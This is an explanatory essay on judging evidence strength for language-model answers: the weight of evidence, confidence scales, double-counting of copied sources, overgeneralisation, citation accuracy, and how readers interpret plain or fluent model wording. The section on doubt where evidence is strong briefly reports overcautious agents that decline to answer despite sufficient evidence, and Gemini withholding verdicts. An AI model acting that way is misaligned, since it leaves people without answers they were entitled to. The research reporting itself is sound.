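Token scores, confidence ratings and activations describe a model. Judging evidence strength requires looking at the sources for a claim and how much each adds to the others. A probability alone doesn't show how much evidence is behind it, although the amount of existing evidence determines how far new evidence should change the probability.

### Probability and weight

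Take two coins, each with an estimated 0.5 chance of landing heads. Nobody has ever tossed the first. Someone has tossed the second 10,000 times and got 5,000 heads. Statisticians describe what they know about each coin with a beta distribution, which shows how plausible every possible chance of heads is. If all chances seemed equally plausible before any tosses, its two parameters are the number of heads plus one and the number of tails plus one. The best estimate is its mean:

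estimate = (heads + 1) ÷ (tosses + 2)

Now suppose each coin lands heads three times in a row.

| Coin | Distribution before | 95% range before | Estimate before | Estimate after three heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never tossed | Beta(1, 1) | 0.025 to 0.975 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Tossed 10,000 times | Beta(5001, 5001) | 0.490 to 0.510 | 0.5 | 0.50015 |

The economist John Maynard Keynes discussed this difference in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). He called the amount of relevant evidence behind a probability its weight. New evidence can raise or lower the probability, but it always adds weight.

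The psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky (1992) similarly distinguished the strength of evidence, such as the share of tosses that land heads, from its weight, such as the number of tosses. They found that people rely too much on strength. Suppose a coin lands on one side 60% of the time, and you have to work out which. Five heads in five tosses and 19 heads in 33 tosses both give a probability of 0.88 that the favoured side is heads, but five heads in five tosses will probably seem more convincing.

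How often a model answers "1911" doesn't show how much evidence it saw for that year. If it gives that answer half the time, its training text might have contained two pages that disagreed about the year, or hundreds. One could test this by adding a new document to the prompt and seeing how far the answers shift, but the shift would also depend on how strongly the model follows documents in its prompt.

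### Separate scales for likelihood and confidence

Some organisations that advise governments report probability and evidence on separate scales. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses terms set out in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010). Its likelihood terms stand for probabilities. For example, "likely" means at least 66%. Its confidence terms run from "very low" to "very high" and have no numerical values. IPCC authors choose them based on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and the degree of agreement.

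American intelligence analysts follow *Analytic Standards* (ICD 203, 2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. It divides likelihood into seven bands, from "almost no chance" (1–5%) to "almost certain" (95–99%). An analyst's confidence in a judgement may depend on the logic behind it, the quantity and quality of the sources, and the analyst's understanding of the topic. To avoid confusion, analysts must not give a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. For example, they can write that an attack is unlikely, then say in a separate sentence that they have low confidence in this judgement because it rests on one informant.

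On either scale, both coins have an even chance of landing heads, but only the estimate for the second deserves high confidence. In the library example, an assistant could also say that the library probably opened in 1911 and add that the only source is one undated page, since its "90%" gives no information about the source.

Two scales are still easy to misuse. "Likely" covers 66–100% for the IPCC and 55–80% in ICD 203, so an 85% probability is "likely" in one system and "very likely" in the other. *Confident, likely, or both?*, a 2020 study of three IPCC special reports, notes that the panel hadn't updated its framework since 2010, despite criticism that the distinctions between its scales were unclear. The intelligence standards were last approved in June 2023, according to *IC Analytic Standards*, a page on the US intelligence community's website. But a research paper from the National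 Intelligence University points out that ICD 203 never defined the confidence levels, so analysts and agencies use them inconsistently.

### Frequent text and independent sources

Suppose a hundred websites copy the year 1911 from the one undated page about the library. A model trained on all of them may give "1911" a higher token probability, but a reader has no more evidence than before, because if the original page is wrong, all the copies are wrong too.

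Many sources fall somewhere between copies and independent reports. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a formula for estimates whose errors follow a normal distribution and are equally large on average. If the errors of k sources have a correlation of ρ with each other, the sources are worth as much as

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. A hundred sources with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about two independent sources, and with a correlation of 1 they are worth one.

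Copying is common in the news. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) found that 18.9% of 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019 had a near-copy at another outlet. Most of the pairs they examined came from news agencies, shared owners or syndication. Some matches were only shared boilerplate, such as login pages, but removing repeated lines left the figure at 18.9%. The true share is probably higher, because the sample left out most of the collection and the software couldn't detect articles that a language model had reworded.

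Several studies have found that models answer more accurately about things that appear often in their training text. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that a fact's frequency strongly predicts whether a model recalls it, and that this relationship appears early in training. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that Pythia-12B, an open model, answered more accurately about people and things whose names appeared more often.

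These studies measure accuracy on questions with known answers. Frequent claims in such datasets are mostly true, so the studies can't show whether models would repeat a frequent falsehood just as readily. They also count mentions without checking how many are independent, and the correlations don't show how frequency affects a model's confidence.

Frequency in the training text can help a model answer correctly even when it isn't evidence for the answer. Larger countries tend to appear more often in the training text of OLMo-2-13B, a model whose training data is public; the correlation between the logarithms of area and frequency is 0.62. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) points out that a model could therefore guess which of two countries is larger by choosing the one it has encountered more often. This would often work, but it would probably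 fail for France and Kazakhstan, since Kazakhstan is larger but likely appears less often.

Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, tried to trace stated confidence to training text. For each answer, they retrieved ten texts that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the request for a probability and the model's reply. They estimated which texts had more influence on the stated number by comparing how training on each would change the model. Across five sets of questions, the texts related to the question were more influential 1.42 times as often as those related to confidence in OLMo2-7B, but only 0.78 times as often in OLMo2-13B. The larger model's stated confidence may therefore depend more on how people write about confidence in general than on text about the question.

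This is weak evidence, because influence estimates for single texts are noisy. The result for OLMo2-13B is also different for average influence, which was higher for texts about the subject. Even if a model's confidence came entirely from such texts, it might reflect the number of mentions rather than the strength of the evidence.

### Sources and copies in the prompt

When an assistant uses a search tool, the software puts the documents it finds into the prompt, and those documents may disagree. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) tested this with contentious questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and real web pages that supported opposite answers. A page's relevance to the question affected the models' answers much more than its style did. Including references or using a confident tone had a neutral or slightly negative effect. The models largely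 ignored cues that a careful person would check, even though a page can closely match the question and still be poor evidence.

Those pages did not vary the source in a controlled way. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, therefore gave 13 open models two conflicting tables about an invented person or thing and varied only the stated source of each table. If the probability of one answer rises from 0.50 to 0.65 when the researchers attribute it to a government agency and the other answer to a social media user, the preference for the agency is 0.15. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both government agencies and newspapers to individual people and social media users. But repeating the information from a less credible source could reverse the preference.

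These prompts didn't contain enough information to determine which table was right. In one test, the models could choose "Can't be answered". When no sources were named, Qwen2.5-32B gave this option an average probability of 59%, and OLMo-2-32B gave it 0.2%. Naming the sources made little difference for most models.

Metales and colleagues tested repetition more directly. They wrote 80 false claims about invented people, presented them as news reports from invented outlets, and asked four models whether each claim was true. The models accepted at most 1% of the claims when no report accompanied them.

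| Model | One report | Three copies from different outlets | Three reports in different words | Three copies, with a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

Three copies of a report had a large effect on the two small models' answers, and a note that the copies shared a source didn't significantly change those answers. For the two Gemini models, the increase from one report to three copies wasn't statistically significant, though Gemini 2.5 Flash had little room for an increase. The models' answers depended on more than the number of reports. Llama accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from one outlet, and its acceptance rate fell to 44% with ten copies from different outlets.

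The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, as expected, since the reports were their only evidence. A better test is to let a model answer "Unsure", which shows whether it is sure without good reason. With that option, phi4 accepted 33% of the false claims after one report and 96% after three copies. All four models are old by the standards of late 2026, and two are small, so current assistants may do better.

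Other evidence suggests that models discount copies. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that exact repetitions affected most of the models it tested much less than the effect of a single message would predict. In *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026) asked models with 1 to 12 billion parameters about invented events and gave them up to five documents containing the answer. Copies and paraphrases of one document didn't significantly improve accuracy, while documents of different genres, such as a news story and a blog post, improved it by 17–47%.

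Ross and colleagues measured whether a model could find an answer that no document disputed, so their result doesn't contradict the experiment with the false claims. A second copy of a document won't help if the model has misread the first, but it may still make the model more likely to accept what it has read. A second description of an event can make the first easier to understand, so the gain from different genres doesn't show that the models recognised independent confirmation.

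In medicine, it can be hard to tell how many separate studies support a claim. Researchers often publish several papers on one clinical trial, and *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) found that models gave too much credit to a second report from the same trial. Such a report may add useful detail, but it doesn't count as another study. Even a separate trial may not support the claim, because its patients may fall outside the group the claim is about.

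### Missing and conflicting evidence

If a model's confidence depended on the strength of the evidence, it would fall when a researcher removed a document that strongly supported the answer. Calibration doesn't guarantee this, because a model can be perfectly calibrated while giving every answer the same confidence, whether or not it has that document.

In *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) tested how the confidence of three Qwen models and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 changes with the available evidence. They gave each model the same problem with different parts of the evidence and sampled ten answers each time to estimate how often it succeeded. In a separate prompt, the model had to choose between answering now and asking for more information. They measured its confidence as the probability of the token for answering, normalised over the two choices.

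Some of the questions require a chain of three facts. To find out when the library in an author's home town opened, for example, you need the author, then the town, then the year. When the models had the first two paragraphs of such a chain but not the third, their confidence averaged 0.71, but they succeeded only 6% of the time. Confidence rose with every relevant paragraph, whether or not it made the question answerable.

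One medical case concerned a newborn with Hirschsprung disease, in which part of the bowel lacks nerve cells. An X-ray can show a blockage, but a biopsy is needed to confirm the cause. Li and colleagues compared Qwen3.5-9B before and after training its confidence to match its success rate.

| Evidence supplied | Success rate | Confidence before training | Confidence after training |
|---|---|---|---|
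| History only | 20% | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| History and X-ray | 40% | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| History, X-ray and biopsy | 100% | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Before it had the decisive test, the untrained model was almost certain that it could answer. Stated confidence also followed changes in the evidence only loosely. In Kimi K2.6, the correlation between changes in stated confidence and changes in success ranged from 0.25 to 0.41 over the three datasets. For the trained scores, the correlation was 0.47 to 0.63, so models can learn to account for which evidence is missing.

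This training still uses the model's own success rate as its target. If a model has memorised the answer, Li and colleagues count even an empty file as sufficient evidence. Their method therefore tests whether model confidence responds to evidence. Measuring how well the evidence supports the answer would require a different target.

Other tests suggest that a model's confidence depends on what is wrong with the evidence. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), missing information lowered confidence by about 4.8 points, but conflicting information had no significant effect. Even after adjusting for the strength of the evidence, confidence was about 5 points higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones.

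*From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that models' confidence didn't properly reflect the unreliability of evidence. Yet unreliable evidence made their answers more accurate, presumably because it still pointed to the right answer. A model that follows such evidence may do well on the test without judging whether the source is trustworthy. These problems aren't limited to supplied documents, since models also answered with certainty in Mazzaccara and colleagues' box stories when the evidence left the question open.

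### Claims that go further than their sources

An answer can also overstate good evidence. Suppose a trial finds that a drug reduced heart attacks among 500 middle-aged men, and a summary says, "The drug reduces heart attacks." The trial may be strong evidence about those men, but the summary also covers older women, for whom the evidence may be weak. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2025) calls such unquantified statements generics. Scientists use them too, and different audiences may understand them differently.

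In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Most models made broader claims than the originals, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26–73% of cases. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people. They describe this as "nearly five times more likely", but an odds ratio usually exaggerates the difference between two percentages. If 10% of the human summaries contained a broad generalisation, the same odds ratio would give 35% for the models, which is three and a half times as many. That is still a large difference, and a reader who saw only the summary could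 not notice it.

A citation lets readers check a claim against its source, but the source may be about the right subject without containing the claim. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how to trace the evidence used by AI agents, treats being cited and being supported as separate properties. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes citations that don't support the claim from citations of pages that don't exist, which are easier to detect automatically.

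*DeepTRACE* (2025) audited public systems including GPT-5, Perplexity, Copilot and Gemini by splitting their answers into statements and checking each one against the listed sources. Another language model judged the statements, after the researchers had compared its ratings with people's. In the systems' deep-research modes, which search more extensively and write longer reports, citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80%. On debate questions, the search systems often gave one-sided and highly confident answers. The deep-research modes were less overconfident but still one-sided.

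*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* reports higher figures from a different test, FACT, with 78% for OpenAI Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. The tests used different questions and systems, so it's unclear how much of the gap comes from how they judge support. Both sets of figures are for systems from 2025.

Even perfect citation accuracy would not show how strong the evidence is. "The library opened in 1911" would pass a citation audit if the cited source were an undated web page that gave that year. An answer could also correctly cite ten newspapers that had all printed the same agency story, or pass while leaving out sources that disagree. Citations may still make readers more confident, but experiments on readers would have to test that.

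### Doubt where the evidence is strong

"Smoking may be linked to lung cancer" understates what decades of independent research have shown. A citation audit wouldn't catch this, because a source showing that smoking causes lung cancer also supports the weaker sentence. Similarly, ODNI tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong.

*Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (2025) calls a search agent overconfident if it answers without enough evidence and overcautious if it has enough but doesn't answer. Reinforcement learning reduced overconfident answering from 63.1% to 35.3%. The trained agents also answered less often overall, which could mean more overcautious errors, but they still had the lowest total error when both kinds were counted.

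Instructions meant to prevent double counting can also cause excessive doubt. Shao and colleagues gave four models six reports about an unknown fact, three from each of two sources. Each report was right 65% of the time, and the prompt stated how strongly reports from the same source were correlated, so the researchers could calculate the exact probability a perfect reasoner would give. Three agreeing reports from one source provided as much evidence as three independent reports at a correlation of 0, about 1.7 at 0.3, and one if they were copies.

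The researchers then told the models to count only the first report from each source. When reports were uncorrelated, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed this instruction almost perfectly, and the average squared difference between their answers and the exact probability rose by 0.044. The rule itself produces about that much error, which implies that both models had been almost exactly right without it. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 did worse with the instruction when reports were uncorrelated and better when they were copies. Documents on the web don't come with information about how they are correlated, so a developer would have to test whether the instruction helps a particular model on realistic documents.

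Gemini 2.5 Pro made a related mistake in the experiment with invented people. After the note that three copies shared one source, it called 90% of the false claims "False" and gave no verdict on the rest. It treated true claims nearly the same way, although a single report is some evidence for a claim. When the researchers added the option "Unsure", the model chose it for every claim.

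## Why listeners take a plain, fluent, detailed answer for a certain one

A reader who doesn't check the sources has to judge an answer by its wording. People have practice at this from listening to each other. When a person says "The library opened in 1911", the lack of a hedge, the easy wording and the exact year can each suggest that the person knows. Nearly all the research on this concerns human speakers, so the same inferences may be wrong for text from a language model.

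### What a plain statement commits a speaker to

In 1975 the philosopher Paul Grice argued that people understand each other partly because they expect each other to follow certain maxims. His maxim of quality tells speakers not to say what they believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for. If a neighbour says the library opened in 1911, a listener who assumes the neighbour is following the maxim can infer that she believes it and has some evidence for it.

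Another philosopher, Timothy Williamson, set a higher standard by arguing that people must assert only what they know. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* points out that a speaker who moves from a plain statement to "I think" or "Probably" seems to retreat from it, which makes sense if the plain statement made a stronger claim.

The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2017) lists the main arguments for Williamson's knowledge rule. "How do you know?" is a proper reply to an assertion, even one that doesn't mention knowledge. "The library opened in 1911, but I don't know that it did" sounds paradoxical, although both halves could be true. And somebody who holds one of a million lottery tickets shouldn't say "My ticket lost" before hearing the result, even though the probability that it lost is 0.999999. Many philosophers find these arguments unconvincing, and Vollet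 (2020) defends a norm of certainty instead. But if the lottery argument is right, a plain statement conveys something that no probability short of 1 can justify by itself. An assistant that dropped its hedges whenever its confidence passed 99% would still break the rule if the odds were its only evidence.

A plain statement can also suggest how the speaker found out. *Still going strong* (von Fintel and Gillies, 2021) gives the example of Billy, who looks out of the window at pouring rain. It is natural for him to say "It is raining" and odd to say "It must be raining." If he only sees people coming in with wet rain gear, and knows that only rain could explain it, he can say either.

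"John must have left" seems weaker than "John left". This is puzzling because in standard logic, something that must be true is true, so adding "must" should never weaken a claim. The linguist Lauri Karttunen, who described the problem in 1972, thought that people hear the sentence as weaker because they value knowledge they reach by inference less than direct knowledge.

Von Fintel and Gillies argue that "must" doesn't weaken a claim, but indicates that the speaker inferred it and did not observe it directly. If a ball is in box A, B or C, and it isn't in A or B, then "So it must be in C" leaves no room for doubt. "It must be raining but perhaps it isn't" sounds contradictory. And someone who says "It must be raining" and then sees sunshine can't defend themselves with "I only said it must be", though a similar defense would work if they had said "It's probably raining".

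Daniel Lassiter, another linguist, found apparent counterexamples in ordinary writing. In one, the seller of an old Ford Mustang whose odometer shows 38,000 miles writes, "it must be 138,000, but I don't know for sure". Von Fintel and Gillies reply that the seller starts to consider more possibilities halfway through the sentence, and wouldn't stand by both halves at once.

The dispute is more about what "must" means than how it sounds. In *Must . . . Stay . . . Strong!* (2010), von Fintel and Gillies accept that listeners can often hear a lack of confidence in it. A listener would gather from "The library must have opened in 1911" that the speaker had worked the year out, but not from "The library opened in 1911", even if the speaker had worked it out in the same way.

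### Confident speakers

In 1995 Jonathan Thomas and Ruth McFadyen proposed the confidence heuristic. They assumed that speakers express more confidence when they have better information, and that listeners find confident statements more persuasive. If two people want the same outcome, this lets the better-informed person's choice prevail without having to explain the evidence.

Pulford, Colman and colleagues tested both assumptions together in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (2018). Students worked in pairs. Each student had a reconstructed picture of a suspect, and the partners discussed which of nine photographs it matched. On most trials, one partner's picture closely resembled the right face and the other's did not resemble anyone. Each student earned 40p if both chose the right face, 20p if both chose the same wrong one, and nothing if they disagreed. A second experiment replaced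 the faces with geometric shapes that participants had to match for size.

| | Faces | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence with strong evidence | 70 | 84 |
| Average confidence with weak evidence | 57 | 68 |
| Trials where the partner with strong evidence prevailed | 61% | 86% |
| Trials where the partner with weak evidence prevailed | 32% | 8% |

In a pilot study, people who had only the weak picture chose the right face 7% of the time. After talking to a better-informed partner, they chose it 60% of the time. Confidence probably wasn't the only reason, since the partners also compared ears and eyebrows, and an accurate description can persuade by itself. But the effect was larger with shapes, which left less to describe. A third experiment found similar effects in conversation and in instant messages, which suggests that people can convey confidence through words alone. The partner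 with strong evidence also tended to suggest an answer first, which may itself have been persuasive.

People who overstate their confidence can benefit from the heuristic. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) had college students compare two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. The students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser and to think that adviser knew more.

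Listeners revise this impression when they learn how often a speaker's confidence is justified. In a 2007 study by Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues, people found a witness who was sure of everything more credible than one who admitted some doubt. But when they learned that both witnesses were wrong about the detail only one had doubted, they found the one who had admitted doubt more credible. In *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)* (MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney, 2008), people chose between two opposing witnesses to a car accident. Their choices depended on whether a witness had been confident about what they got right, rather than on confidence or accuracy alone.

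Palmeira and Heath (2025) report in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* that people who tend to think reflectively see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, except where the situation allows high certainty.

Listeners also have reason to discount a speaker's confidence when the speaker gains by misleading them, as when a used-car dealer promises that a car will last five more years. In *Confidence signalling aids deception in strategic interactions*, Pulford, Mangiarulo and Colman (2025) repeated the shape task with payments that let better-informed players profit from misrepresenting their confidence. The better-informed players tried to do this on a substantial minority of trials.

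### Ease of reading

Psychologists call the ease of taking in information "processing fluency". In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) tested whether it affects belief. They showed 229 students 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", on a white screen, some in clear colours and others in colours that were harder to see. The students judged the statements that were harder to see true about as often as chance would predict, and the clear ones more often. The difference was small, about 0.13 standard deviations.

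Showing a statement in high colour contrast may not make people more likely to believe it. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, ran two online studies in which people read high-contrast statements faster than low-contrast ones but were no more likely to believe them. When Aktepe and Heck combined their results with the published studies, the effect looked less robust than psychologists had thought.

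There is much better evidence for repetition: people tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. It found signs that small studies with weak results were missing from the literature, and after correcting for this it estimated the effect at 0.37 standard deviations. If ratings followed a normal distribution, the average repeated statement would be rated above about 64% of new ones. The effect varied widely between studies. It can occur even when people have the relevant knowledge, but it doesn't reliably occur for extremely implausible statements.

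A repeated statement is easier to process, and many psychologists think this is why it seems truer. According to *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, the usual explanation is that people have learned that statements that are easy to process tend to be true. There is only one right year for the library's opening and many wrong ones, so a year that someone keeps hearing is more likely to be right. But repetition may also make a statement seem truer by strengthening links between ideas in memory, so the meta-analysis only indirectly supports the explanation based on ease of processing.

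If people have learned this association, they should be able to unlearn it. In *Reversing the Truth Effect*, Unkelbach (2007) trained people on statements where the easily processed ones were usually false. Afterwards, they rated easily processed statements as less true. Training with colour contrast also changed how they judged repeated statements.

None of these experiments compared polished prose with clumsy prose. Good organisation could plausibly make a paragraph seem truer, as repetition does for a sentence, but the studies of colour contrast are a reason not to assume that ease of reading always has this effect.

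### Specific details

Trivial details can make a witness more persuasive. In experiments that Brad Bell and Elizabeth Loftus published in 1989, people acting as jurors read about a robbery and murder in a shop. Some read that a witness remembered exactly which items a customer had bought, while others read that the witness remembered only that he had bought a few things. The detail affected the jurors' judgements of guilt even when it had nothing to do with the culprit. They also thought the witness who gave details had a better memory and had paid more attention.

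The whole of a detailed account is never more likely to be true than any part of it. Suppose someone claims that the library opened in 1911, in a former grain store, with 400 books. The chain rule that gives the probability of a string of tokens also applies to a series of claims:

P(year and building and books) = P(year) × P(building | year) × P(books | year, building)

If the year has a probability of 0.9, the building 0.8 given that the year is right, and the number of books 0.7 given that both are right, the account as a whole has a probability of

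0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504

So the answer is barely more likely than not to be entirely true. Adding another detail would lower that probability unless the detail were certain to be right whenever the others were. The 0.8 already allows for dependence between the claims. Someone who is right about the year has probably seen a good source, which makes them more likely to be right about the building too.

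People often miss that adding a detail to a claim cannot make it more likely to be true. In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported on two groups of professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations, and gave a higher figure.

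The jurors who trusted the detailed witness weren't necessarily making that mistake. A listener may think a speaker who gives only the year has a 60% chance of being right about it, but raise that to 90% if the speaker also mentions the grain store and the 400 books, because few people would know such things without having read about the library. The listener can, without contradiction, give the year a probability of 0.9 and the full account 0.504. The details are evidence that the speaker knows the history, but only if people who don't know it rarely supply such details.

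### Words for probability

A speaker who does hedge can't be sure how listeners will understand the hedge. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA office that wrote national intelligence estimates, gave an example in 1964. A 1951 estimate had called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Kent had meant a chance of about 65%. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant, their figures ranged from 20% to 80%.

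Official definitions only partly solve the problem. In studies published in 2009 and 2014, David Budescu and colleagues asked people to interpret sentences from IPCC reports. Participants' estimates for terms such as "very likely" tended to be closer to 50% than the panel's definitions, but they matched the definitions better when the numerical range appeared next to the term.

Changing "The library opened in 1911" to "The library probably opened in 1911" would therefore lower some readers' confidence more than others'. A hedge could mislead many readers even if it conveyed the model's confidence accurately to the average reader, which is the standard Yona, Aharoni and Geva used.

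### Whether the cues work for language models

All these inferences depend on people who know the answer speaking differently from people who don't. A neighbour who has never read about the library will usually hesitate, hedge or leave out the details, because inventing them takes effort and she risks embarrassment if someone checks. Pulford and colleagues stress that the confidence heuristic works only if most people express confidence in line with their information.

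A language model can produce a fluent sentence with a specific year whether or not it has reliable information about the library. The effect on a listener follows from Bayes' rule. If p is the probability that the speaker has the right answer before the listener hears how it is worded, the revised probability is

p × a ÷ (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

where a is the chance of a plain, detailed answer when the speaker is right, and b is the chance of one when the speaker is wrong. The figures below are invented, with p at 0.5.

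| Speaker | Plain and detailed when right | Plain and detailed when wrong | Chance that a plain, detailed answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour | 80% | 10% | 89% |
| Assistant | 98% | 95% | 51% |

The neighbour's wording raises the listener's estimate from 50% to 89%, while the assistant's raises it by less than one percentage point. A reader who treated the assistant like the neighbour would be overconfident by almost 40 points. The assistant's rare hedges are more informative. It hedges 2% of the time when it is right and 5% when it is wrong, so a hedged answer has only a 29% chance of being right. This fits Liu and Cohan's finding that, for most models they tested, whether a model hedged was more informative than which hedge it used.

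Real assistants may do better or worse than these figures, depending on how their developers train them to word answers. They also sometimes decline to answer, so listeners may learn something from getting an answer at all that they can't learn from its style. But in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a familiar name could stop the model from refusing even when it lacked the requested fact.

One can reply that readers don't need the wording to carry information. Railway timetables and encyclopedias consist almost entirely of plain statements, and people are right to rely on them because they are usually correct. If an assistant is right 90% of the time, a reader who believes each plain statement with 90% confidence is well calibrated, and given the figures in the table, the wording would hardly change that. This kind of trust requires only that the assistant has a good record, not that it knows anything or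 follows a norm of assertion.

An assistant's record of accuracy justifies trust only on similar questions. Suppose someone asks an assistant 90 questions about well-known facts, of which it gets 98% right, and ten about small-town history, of which it gets 40% right. Its overall accuracy is about 92%. A reader who is 92% confident in every answer is calibrated over the whole set but overconfident by 52 percentage points on the small-town history questions.

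A human speaker would often change their wording at this point, which would warn the listener. The neighbour might be fluent about national history but start to say "I think" when the conversation reached the library. If the assistant words both kinds of answer alike, readers have to work out for themselves when to be careful, by noticing that the subject is obscure or by checking some answers. The witness experiments and Unkelbach's training suggest that people can learn how far to trust a cue when they find out which statements were wrong. But someone who asks about a small-town library usually doesn't know the answer, and may never find out that the year was wrong.

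## Experiments on people who read model answers

In the invented figures for an assistant's wording, a plain, detailed answer raised the chance that it was right by less than one percentage point. A reader who knew this would ignore the wording. Several research teams have tested how readers respond to model answers, but they measured different reactions, and a result about one may not hold for another.

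| What researchers measure | A question that would measure it |
|---|---|
| User confidence, or belief in this answer | How likely is it that the library opened in 1911? |
| Trust in the system | How far would you trust this assistant's answers? |
| Reliance | Will you use the year, or look it up first? |
| The reader's guess at the model's confidence | How sure do you think the model is? |

A reader's confidence in an answer can differ from their willingness to act on it, their general trust in the assistant, and how certain they think the model is. Someone who thinks the date 1911 is 60% likely to be right may repeat it in conversation, where a mistake is harmless, but look it up before having it engraved on a plaque. Someone who generally trusts an assistant may doubt a reply that begins with "I'm not sure". A reader can also think that the model is certain but wrong.

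### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Steyvers and colleagues measured user confidence. In their two main experiments, 301 people in the United States each read a model's explanations of its answers to 40 questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from the exam collection MMLU, and GPT-4o mini (labeled GPT-4o in the paper) answered trivia questions. The researchers expected most of the exam questions to be too hard for the participants, who would then have to judge mainly by the explanation.

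For the multiple-choice questions, model confidence was the probability of the chosen letter, normalised over the four options. For the trivia questions, it was P(True), the probability the model assigned to its own answer being true. Participants never saw these figures.

In the first experiment, 122 people read default explanations, which the models wrote without any instruction about how certain to sound.

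| Model | ECE of model confidence | ECE of user confidence | AUROC of model confidence | AUROC of user confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.781 | 0.593 |

Steyvers and colleagues call the difference in ECE the calibration gap and the difference in AUROC the discrimination gap. The discrimination gap is large for all three models. Given one right and one wrong answer, readers would rate the right one higher about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model's own probabilities would be higher for the right answer about 75% of the time or more. The models' probabilities therefore contained a good deal of information about which answers were doubtful, but readers received very little of it.

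This may be partly because the researchers gave the model its answer and then asked for an explanation, so the model was justifying a choice it could no longer change. An assistant that compared several options before choosing one might give readers more information for judging its answer.

UC Irvine (2025), where the researchers work, announced the study by saying that people generally overestimate how accurate model answers are. On the exam questions, most of the readers' calibration error was overconfidence. Part of that overconfidence could come from the choice of questions, which the researchers picked to spread model confidence fairly evenly from low to high. GPT-4o mini got 85% of the original 5,000 trivia questions right, but only 63% of the 336 in the experiment. A reader who gave every answer an 85% chance of being right would have been well calibrated on the full set and overconfident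 by 22 percentage points in the experiment. But the choice of questions can't explain the result for PaLM 2, which was right about half the time on both the full exam and the selected questions, and whose readers had the highest ECE. It also doesn't explain why readers were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject did no better. For GPT-3.5, participants who expected to get more than half of the questions on the subject right themselves had an AUROC of 0.600, compared with 0.579 for the others, with no evidence of a real difference.

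### Longer explanations

In the second experiment, another 179 people read replies in nine styles. Each style combined a confidence phrase ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") with a long explanation, a short one or none. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. Replies without an explanation were about nine words in total, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]."

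User confidence was lowest after "not sure", higher after "somewhat sure" and highest after "sure", for all three models. It also rose with the length of the explanation, from none to short to long. The extra text didn't help readers spot mistakes. The average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the analysis gave moderate evidence of no difference.

This experiment used model text to test whether details make an answer more believable, an effect that earlier research had mostly shown with human speakers. Readers were wrong to treat length as a sign of accuracy, because the same model wrote every version and gave the same answer to a given question each time.

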